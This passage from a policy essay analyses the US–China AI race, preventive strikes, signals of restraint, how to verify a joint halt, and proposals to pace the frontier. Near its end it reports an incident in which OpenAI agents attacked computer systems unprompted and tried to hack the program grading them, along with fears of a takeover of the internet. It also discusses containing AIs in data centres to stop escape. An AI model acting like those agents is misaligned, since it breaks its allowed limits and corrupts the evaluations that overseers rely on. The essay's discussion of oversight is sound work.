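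Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also hide, disperse and defend their facilities, so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient. States cannot fully combine resilience with MAIM, which requires data centres to stay exposed. Resilience is the better policy if AI progress is gradual and no project is about to bring dominance. If a project is about to bring dominance, resilience protects it too, and a frightened rival may attack before the defences are finished.

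### What the 1981 strike achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Conditions favoured the attacker. The target was a single, known site that had not yet begun operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, but Israel suffered no severe consequences.

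After the raid destroyed the reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium secretly at several sites and put far more people and money into the work. Inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War found a programme much larger than outsiders had suspected. Historians still argue about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by closing off the plutonium route, or brought one closer by turning a limited effort into a determined one. Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began, and the war and the inspections that followed dismantled the programme.

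An attack on an AI project would probably have the same weakness. Bombs can destroy chips and buildings, but the researchers would still know how to train the model, and copies of it might survive elsewhere. The developer's government would have a strong reason to rebuild in smaller, hidden facilities. These would be harder to watch and hit, so a second attempt at MAIM would be more difficult than the first.

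In a close race, however, a delay may be all the follower wants. If it is three months behind, an attack that sets the leader back six months would put the follower ahead. The former leader would then have the same reason to attack, and, unlike Iraq in 1981, it would have nuclear weapons.

### How likely is a preventive war?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that push states towards preventive war and apply them to AGI in three scenarios. They conclude that the absolute probability of war is low, and that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

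That second finding may seem surprising, because most of the debate is about whether a frightened follower would attack. But a follower would have to attack a stronger state based on a forecast of what AGI could do, while a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and might use it to win. A follower that came close to matching the leader could therefore become the target. This temptation does not always lead to war, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it had a nuclear monopoly in the 1940s.

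Several conditions must hold together before a follower attacks:

- **Belief in the power shift.** Its leaders must expect the rival's AI to transform the balance of power. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the RAND research, answers the question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American projects closely, but notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. They could see everything the Americans were doing and still not feel threatened.
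- **Speed.** The shift must be too fast for the follower to adapt. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge over many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would justify a war.
- **A workable attack.** The leaders must think that they can destroy enough of the project to matter, which both RAND and the MIRI author doubt.
- **Acceptable cost.** They must also prefer the risk of nuclear retaliation to the risk of waiting.

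If each of the four conditions had an independent 50% chance of holding, all four would hold about 6% of the time. But they are not independent. A dramatic public demonstration of a new AI weapon could convince leaders both that the threat was real and that it was arriving quickly, so the danger of an attack could rise suddenly after years of seeming remote.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and his co-authors among those who consider it least likely. The two groups differ partly because they are estimating different things. Hendrycks and colleagues predict sabotage of any kind, beginning with hacking, and think missile strikes will probably be unnecessary, whereas Burdette and Demelash estimate the chance of war. Both could be right, since the same doubtful follower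 in the opening table rejects a missile strike but chooses covert sabotage.

They also make different assumptions about how governments will see AI. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that leaders will recognise superintelligence as a threat to their survival in time to act. The political scientist Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats their proposal as an example of the hype about military AI. Governments' behaviour so far gives the sceptics some support. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. But governments do not yet feel in danger, so their current behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act if they felt threatened.

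An article for the Lowy Institute places the United States and China in a "suicide region" like Tan's and predicts that a state that fears defeat will launch its own unsafe AI first. Such a state would not need missiles or have to find its rival's facilities. This may be a more realistic danger than an air raid, at least if the state is only a few months behind.

### Could the leader promise restraint?

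Patell and Guest look for ways to make the follower less afraid. They define restraint as a decision by the United States not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if it had AI that made this easy. Restraint would not require the United States to stop developing AI or give up its lead. Chinese military researchers have treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, as a sign of American state power, so a promise of restraint might also have to cover what companies build.

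An imperfect promise can still be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a follower assigns a 90% probability to each of three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will gain one, and that the leader would then use it to dominate others. Multiplying these gives a *q* of about 0.73. For the strike in the first row of the opening table, the benefit of attacking is then 0.58, more than the cost of 0.50. If the promise lowers the third probability to 70%, the benefit drops to 0.45 and waiting becomes the better choice.

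The leader could try to do this with costly signals, actions that reveal its intentions or change its incentives because they require it to give something up. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Dominance may be worth the embarrassment |
| Sunk cost | Heavy spending now on making AI obey its rules | An aggressive leader would spend the money too |
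| Instalment cost | The same spending, spread over future years | An aggressive leader would spend the money too |
| Reducible cost | Valuable assets that the leader gets back if it keeps its word | The assets may be worth too little |

Spending fails as a signal of peaceful intent because both peaceful and aggressive leaders want to avoid an attack. An aggressive leader gains even more from appearing peaceful, since it expects to dominate everyone later. If dominance is worth 100 to it, it will spend 30 to keep its rivals calm, so the spending doesn't show them which kind of leader it is.

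Two problems weaken all these signals. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the leader today may be trivial once the leader has superintelligence. In the example, a penalty of 120 would deter the aggressive leader, but not if AI raised the value of dominance to 1,000. The leader might also stop caring what other countries think of it. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Voters may replace a cautious government with an aggressive one, and officials who sincerely promise restraint may think differently once they have overwhelming power.

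Foreclosure guarantees make domination difficult or impossible, whatever the leader intends. The leader might build AI that can't design decisive weapons, or AI that refuses to help dominate other countries no matter who gives the order. A rival that could confirm such a guarantee would not have to fear the leader changing its mind.

Such a restriction would be very hard to confirm. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can easily remove its refusals. The leader would also have to prove that it had no secret system without these limits. AI that did only peaceful research might still invent something that the leader could turn into a weapon. Each system would also have to pass the restriction on to any successor it helped to build. Passing it on could make AI less safe in another way, because people need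 to be able to change a system's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several modest measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its models should behave, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. It could also give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes. However, new rules for AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were coming.

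Their more speculative ideas include keeping many of the leader's AI chips in a foreign country. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked someone. Another idea is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. Its makers would have to stop both the owner and the enemy from deceiving it about who attacked whom.

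Patell and Guest accept that none of this would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain, and wanted to use, a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful about reassuring uncertain rivals, though these are also less likely to attack. Restraint would help most with a follower close to deciding on war. Such a follower might not need a permanent guarantee if it expected to catch up within a few years, because it would have to trust the leader only until then.

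## How long could a joint halt hold?

A joint halt is possible even between governments that expect each other to cheat, because each can inspect the other. If only one state promised restraint, its rival would have to trust it. A joint halt can hold only while inspectors would discover cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

### What inspectors would have to see

Developers train AI models in data centres with thousands of specialised chips. To confirm that a rival has stopped, a government has to find the rival's chips, get inspectors into the data centres, and check that nobody is using the chips for a forbidden training run. It also has to watch research, because developers with better algorithms can get more capability out of the same chips.

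Chips are the easiest to track, since only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the first proposal described below, estimates that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others.

Inspecting a data centre is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines a system for parties that don't trust each other. Network taps capture the traffic between machines, and the operator commits to a record of it. Inspectors then check random parts of the record on computers with no outside connection. If 1% of the entries came from a forbidden run, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But sampling can't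 reveal traffic that bypassed the taps, so inspectors also need access to the building.

Governments do not have all this equipment yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that governments could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The cost seems modest. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated it at single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

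Research leaves the least physical evidence, since a new algorithm may start as an idea and a small experiment. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

### Two designs

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario of what it thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to regulate AI jointly. They let it improve under a shared ceiling until 2035, when it matches the best human experts, then pause for five years and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario. During the pause, enormous numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment inside data centres built to keep them from escaping.

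In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a stricter agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would stop AI much earlier and has no end date. Its main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some near-frontier models needed in 2025, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only methods on an approved list. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

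Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a large illegal training run on unmonitored chips would be very slow. The limit on further training of existing models is easier to evade, because 16 H100s could exceed it in about ten weeks.

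| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops** | Progress beyond the level of top human experts | Large training runs and frontier research |
| **Permits** | Expert-level AI in monitored data centres | Existing models, small runs, and approved uses such as self-driving cars |
| **Inspects** | Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres | Chip factories, larger clusters, training code and data, and researchers' work |
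| **Answers cheating with** | Destruction of data centres built since the deal | Sanctions, then stronger action to disrupt the project |
| **Ends** | Around 2040 in the scenario | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

The designs differ partly because they guard against different failures. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, so they would stop well short of the danger. Plan A gives more weight to the risk that a halt will collapse before anyone has solved alignment, so it proposes working quickly during the halt, using the most capable AI judged to be containable.

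### How fast could a cheat catch up?

Plan A would have to hold for years after both sides stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time each side would have to react if the other secretly resumed.

In the paper's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

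Suppose the gap is 60 points and the follower gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 through diffusion from the leader. While the leader also gains 10 points a month, the follower stays six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Once the gap has fallen to 30 points, diffusion adds only 4 points a month, and near the end nearly all of the follower's gains come from its own research.

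In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. In the example, δ is 8/60 and *u* is 4.

Gan's main case also assumes that the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. For both figures to hold, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. That percentage is an inference from the two figures, which are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured it directly.

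In the paper's model of a joint halt, both sides stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. Total computing power doubles every six months, but because of diminishing returns, the capacity to do research doubles only once a year. The visible gap between the two sides stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to use. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the halt, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months after two.

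The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. Suppose the leader can restart at once and inspectors take ten months to discover a secret project. The inspectors would be in time if the follower cheated on the first day, but too late if it waited a year to start cheating. A 1989 study of START verification, which Gan cites, applied the same test to nuclear inspection, that inspectors had to discover cheating while the United States could still take effective countermeasures.

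### When monitoring costs too much

A longer window makes cheating easier to deter because inspectors have more time to find it. Gan models this as a game with invented payoffs. Each side gets 2.5 if both keep the halt and 1 if both race. If one side cheats while the other keeps waiting, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without inspections, these payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

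If inspectors find the cheating in time, the other side restarts and the cheat gets only 1, the same as from a race. Cheating is therefore no better than halting once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1 are together worth 2.5, the value of a joint halt. As the window shrinks, inspections must become more intensive to keep the chance at 32%, so they cost more. Neither side will spend more than 1.5 on them, since that is all it gains from a joint halt over a race.

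| Months into the halt | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each side will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than bear the cost. Even before then, both could still end up racing.

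A halt that meets this condition might still not feel safe. Monitoring that only just deters cheating would miss 68% of attempts or find them too late. To catch 90% of them at the start of the halt, each side would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. The affordable level of monitoring suits a government that weighs its rival's incentives and expects its rival to do the same, but it offers much less to one that fears a reckless rival.

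The date at which cooperation fails depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the main case | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
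| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the halt safer, so both sides gain more by keeping it. In the model, the halt lasts 36 months, and a follower that began cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

### What this means for a five-year pause

None of the dates in the table comes near Plan A's 60 months. Scheduling a longer halt does not help. Gan models a variant in which AI takes twice as long to develop and the halt is planned to last 72 months. Cooperation still fails at about month 19, or month 27.8 with matched safety research.

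But these dates are not forecasts, because they depend on payoffs and a cost of monitoring that Gan chose. Gan says no evidence shows how much governments value survival and control. The estimates of the follower's lag and catch-up time are also judgements. The case also assumes that AI is frozen once it can automate software engineering, an earlier stage than the expert-level AI at which Plan A would pause.

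The assumption about compute matters most for Plan A. In Gan's main case, compute grows about ninefold by month 18.9. Plan A projects slower growth by the time of its pause, between 25% and 100% a year from 2034 to 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. At 60% a year, near the middle of that range, a ninefold rise would take almost five years. So if the rest of Gan's model applied, this slower growth might let Plan A's pause last about as long as intended. A government could also stop chip production, which would almost completely stop compute growth.

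The halt may also be less durable than the payoffs above suggest, because they assume fairly mild risks. Using the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan finds that a leader that discovers cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the threat is believable at once, but avoiding a race is worth less, so cooperation fails almost immediately at the original cost of monitoring.

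However, the model assumes that a follower wins a decisive position by reaching the leader's frozen level, which may be wrong. In the same calibration, the leader still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. This is because once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and the leader's research is much more productive after the restart. The time a follower needs to catch up therefore matters as much as the model implies only if a brief lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a government could use it for an attack.

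### What a leader can afford alone

A country that can't get an agreement might still halt by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead at four to eight months but forecasts that China would need about a year to close it. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so its progress would slow if those stopped improving.

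In Gan's model, a 12-month halt by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint halt of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%, but an agreement can last longer. If both sides keep to it, the risk falls to about 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36.

Those figures assume that the first country to build expert-level AI ends the danger from the other's programme. If the second programme continues, a 12-month halt by the leader leaves a 94% risk, and a 24-month joint halt leaves 79%. The two countries would then need both a long pause and an agreement about what happens after it.

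The leader could also slow down without stopping. At full speed in the model, it uses half its compute to make AI more capable. It could cut this share to 0.85% and barely keep its lead, but it would take nearly four years to finish, and the global risk would be 72%, mostly from the follower. If it instead used 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety, the global risk would fall to 41%.

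That division matches one of the AI Futures Project's proposals for American companies, which would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research. The group has also proposed two other rules. Companies could automate AI research only with models at least nine months old, or they could keep the monthly risk below a ceiling set by outside assessors. Gan tested versions of these rules against a follower that kept racing:

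| Domestic rule | Risk from the leader alone | Global risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Research uses older models | 68% | 87% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 65% | 97% |

Both rules make the leader's project safer but increase the danger to the world, because they slow the leader most in the last stage, when AI is most dangerous. That gives a less careful follower time to catch up, so the world has two very dangerous projects for longer. Like Bostrom, the AI Futures Project recommends slowing down late, when more capable AIs can help with safety research. That advice is sounder if the United States and China slow down together. The group would also let the United States relax a risk ceiling if China accelerated, whereas Gan's ceiling is fixed.

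If better security halved the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the longest safe halt would grow from 12 months to about 15. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as tighter chip controls might, would extend it to only 13.4 months.

### Can inspectors keep up with better algorithms?

Limits on training runs become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval under their draft, could after a little over four years produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. A limit that exempts hobbyists would then also allow models the agreement was meant to prevent.

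Sudden breakthroughs are harder to prepare for. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven. A similar discovery during a halt could use up two years of the safety margin at once, and the agreement's inspectors might not hear of it.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They admit that banning research is usually a bad idea, but they think this ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to break it. Inspectors would interview researchers and check larger training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be a sign of forbidden work. These checks would be much less likely to catch a few people testing their ideas on small, unmonitored clusters.

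Plan A would make AI research public and regulate what companies do with it in their data centres. *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the appeal of public research as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". A company that had to publish its discoveries would be paying for research that also helped its competitors, so it would have less reason to look for more powerful algorithms. Other governments would also be able to see what was coming.

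But a hidden project could read the same papers. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a project using the 1.5% of chips that investigators missed would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That is long enough for the plan's timetable, but it depends on keeping algorithms from improving much faster than expected. The paper accepts that if dangerous AI ever runs on ordinary academic computers, a deal between states that distrust each other becomes impossible. Neither design solves this problem permanently. The draft agreement would delay it longer if the research ban worked, but the ban would mean policing what scientists may study.

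### Compute that piles up during a pause

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that Plan A would make a failed halt much more dangerous than no halt. The plan restrains software from about 2030 but lets compute grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who cheated could also use all the algorithms that researchers had published but regulators had banned.

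To address this danger, Plan A proposes that each side build its data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival to keep running. If the United States cheated, China would withhold permission and bomb the data centres, ideally without killing anyone or attacking American soil. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that both governments agree to the arrangement and make their projects easy to hit.

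Forethought doubts that governments could detect cheating and respond within days, before the cheating country copied its best models elsewhere or sent troops to defend its data centres. It also doubts that they would want to respond. If the United States cheated, China might not attack for fear of retaliation, as in nuclear deterrence. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, and by then these could make up most of both countries' economies. The destruction would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much in the older stockpiles that would survive.

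One fix Forethought suggests is to have reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy before anyone could intervene.

It instead prefers to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. This avoids the chip stockpile, and governments could add compute later if they changed their minds, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. But software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. Large models that reason in readable text may also be safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people can't follow.

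The right choice depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an uncontrolled explosion is almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster adds little harm. But if the risk would be 10% because scarce compute would prevent an explosion, a stockpile of compute could create the danger the halt was meant to avoid.

### Secrets and outsiders

Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a state's security. Inspectors who check training code for compliance also learn how a company builds its AI systems, and a map of data centres shows an enemy where to strike. The model's cost of monitoring covers only resources, not this security risk, so cooperation could fail sooner than the dates above suggest.

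Under the draft agreement, inspectors could examine code and data on site and would log what they looked at, but they could not take storage devices away. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive information might still leak. Plan A protects fewer secrets because it requires companies to publish their algorithms.

The United States would lose the most from this openness because it is ahead. Forethought expects China to nearly catch up in compute under Plan A and to gain the best American algorithms. *Introducing Plan A* describes a guaranteed tie as a reason for China to sign, but the same tie gives the United States a reason to refuse. The tie could also shorten the halt. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months even if it starts six months behind, which is too fast for affordable inspections to deter. A deal that makes the two sides more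 equal therefore needs cheaper monitoring than one that preserves the lead.

Countries outside the agreement are less of an immediate threat. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to reach the current frontier. They propose denying chips to governments that refuse to join, offering access to AI to those that do, and using sanctions or stronger measures against any that try to build superintelligence. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

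The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a useful comparison because it also relies on inspections and on controlling specialised equipment. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. Most people would still call the treaty a partial success. With the same record, a ban on superintelligence would have failed to stop four countries from building it, and even one might be enough to defeat the ban's purpose.

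More members would also complicate Plan A's threat of destruction. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country alone could stop a European project. Forethought points out that the United States would then depend on China's help to protect itself, and that China and Europe might cheat together.

### Who decides when it ends?

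Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would run an executive council that acts only by consensus. Technical staff could tighten or loosen the limits for 30 days in an emergency, but either country could veto the change. The ban stays in force until both countries agree to lift it, so a government that wanted to resume would have to persuade the other or break with the agreement.

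Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong safeguards against misuse and a single development project under international monitoring. But the two governments would still have to judge whether these conditions were met, and a government that was falling behind economically might be more lenient.

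Plan A has a target year, but Kokotajlo says in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment. His group has a political reason for not planning a much longer pause. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START and New START limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. These cases are stronger evidence about how relations between governments change than about AI, but any long halt would face the same changes.

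People might also hand over part of the decision. In Plan A, the expert-level AIs receive final control over nuclear weapons and other means of breaking the deal once everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned. Elected or ruling politicians keep control of ordinary policy. If the AIs then advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, the essay's author would accept their advice. Handing over this control would remove some of the pressure to restart early, because no government could abandon the halt on its own. But it would also give AIs great power before anyone had solved alignment for superintelligence, based on tests that had to be right the first time.

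## Who is racing, and who has tried to slow down?

Neither the United States nor China has signed anything like Plan A. In a coordination game, whether a state should race depends on what it expects its rival to do, so a state that misjudges its rival can race by mistake. The United States came close to making this mistake in the Second World War, when it raced Germany to build an atomic bomb.

### The race against Germany

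German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium could be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. American and British scientists had good reason to think they were behind. But in 1942, as the United States began building the Manhattan Project's factories, German officials concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and kept only a modest programme of reactor research.

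In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team learned from papers it found in Strasbourg that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned that winter because he had joined only to stop Germany from being the only country with the bomb. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that they never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They tested a bomb ten weeks later, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

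By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan, and some officials already had the Soviet Union in mind. A government that starts racing because of one rival may therefore keep going after that rival drops out. The project's secrecy, which was meant to keep information from Germany, also helped create a new competitor. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, which he took as a sign of secret work.

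The United States may still have been right to start, because in 1941 nobody outside Germany could rule out a German bomb, and guessing wrong could have been disastrous. The comparison with AI is also limited because a bomb has no goals of its own. The Americans could control what they built even though no rival was racing them. A country that mistakenly raced to build superintelligence could lose control of it even if nobody else was racing.

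### The pause nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

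No leading laboratory stopped, and no government forced one to. Sam Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but the company kept improving GPT-4. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April and released its Gemini models in December. Musk registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared and launched it in July.

The letter was a poor test of whether a halt can hold. Most signatories had no AI development of their own to stop, and a company that did stop would have had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. Signatures alone did not change the companies' incentives or what they knew about each other.

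Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He argues that the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for alignment research, but governments could have used the time to start setting up inspections and chip tracking, which takes years and did not have to wait for more capable models.

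### What Amodei asked for

By 2026 some of the pressure to slow down was coming from inside the companies. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Amodei published his essay in September.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire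 internet. He adds that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
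- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says this pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. His proposal resembles the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh model, in which capabilities grow only as fast as safety. The *Statement on Superintelligence* goes much further and calls for a prohibition.

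Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei's essay also limits how much democracies can slow down: by no more than the lead American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and thinks that even if China avoided those risks, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

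Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but this limit makes that much time hard to get. Public Chinese models were only months behind in December, and even if American progress stopped, China might catch up in about a year. Democracies acting alone could therefore gain a year at best. Any further delay would require an agreement with China or measures that slow China down.

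Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. He argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this lead will matter more as AI does more of the research. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so it might be able to slow down for a while and still stay ahead. But the advantage depends on export controls holding, and Parrack also considers what happens if they fail.

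Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. Unlike in 2023, a slowdown now had support from the heads of three leading companies. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has less to lose from a rule that holds everyone to the same pace. This is a reason for someone else to write the rule, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

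Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei never explains how a lead in AI models would become military dominance, which also takes factories, energy and trained people. He also thinks Amodei's essay is contradictory, because itaccepts that AI might escape human control when discussing safety but treats AI as an obedient tool of whichever state owns it when discussing China. The contradiction is only partial, since Amodei does mention that Chinese projects would run alignment risks. Still, the fear of Chinese drones is a weaker reason to race the more likely it is that nobody could control the AI that designs them.

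### What Anthropic has done since

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

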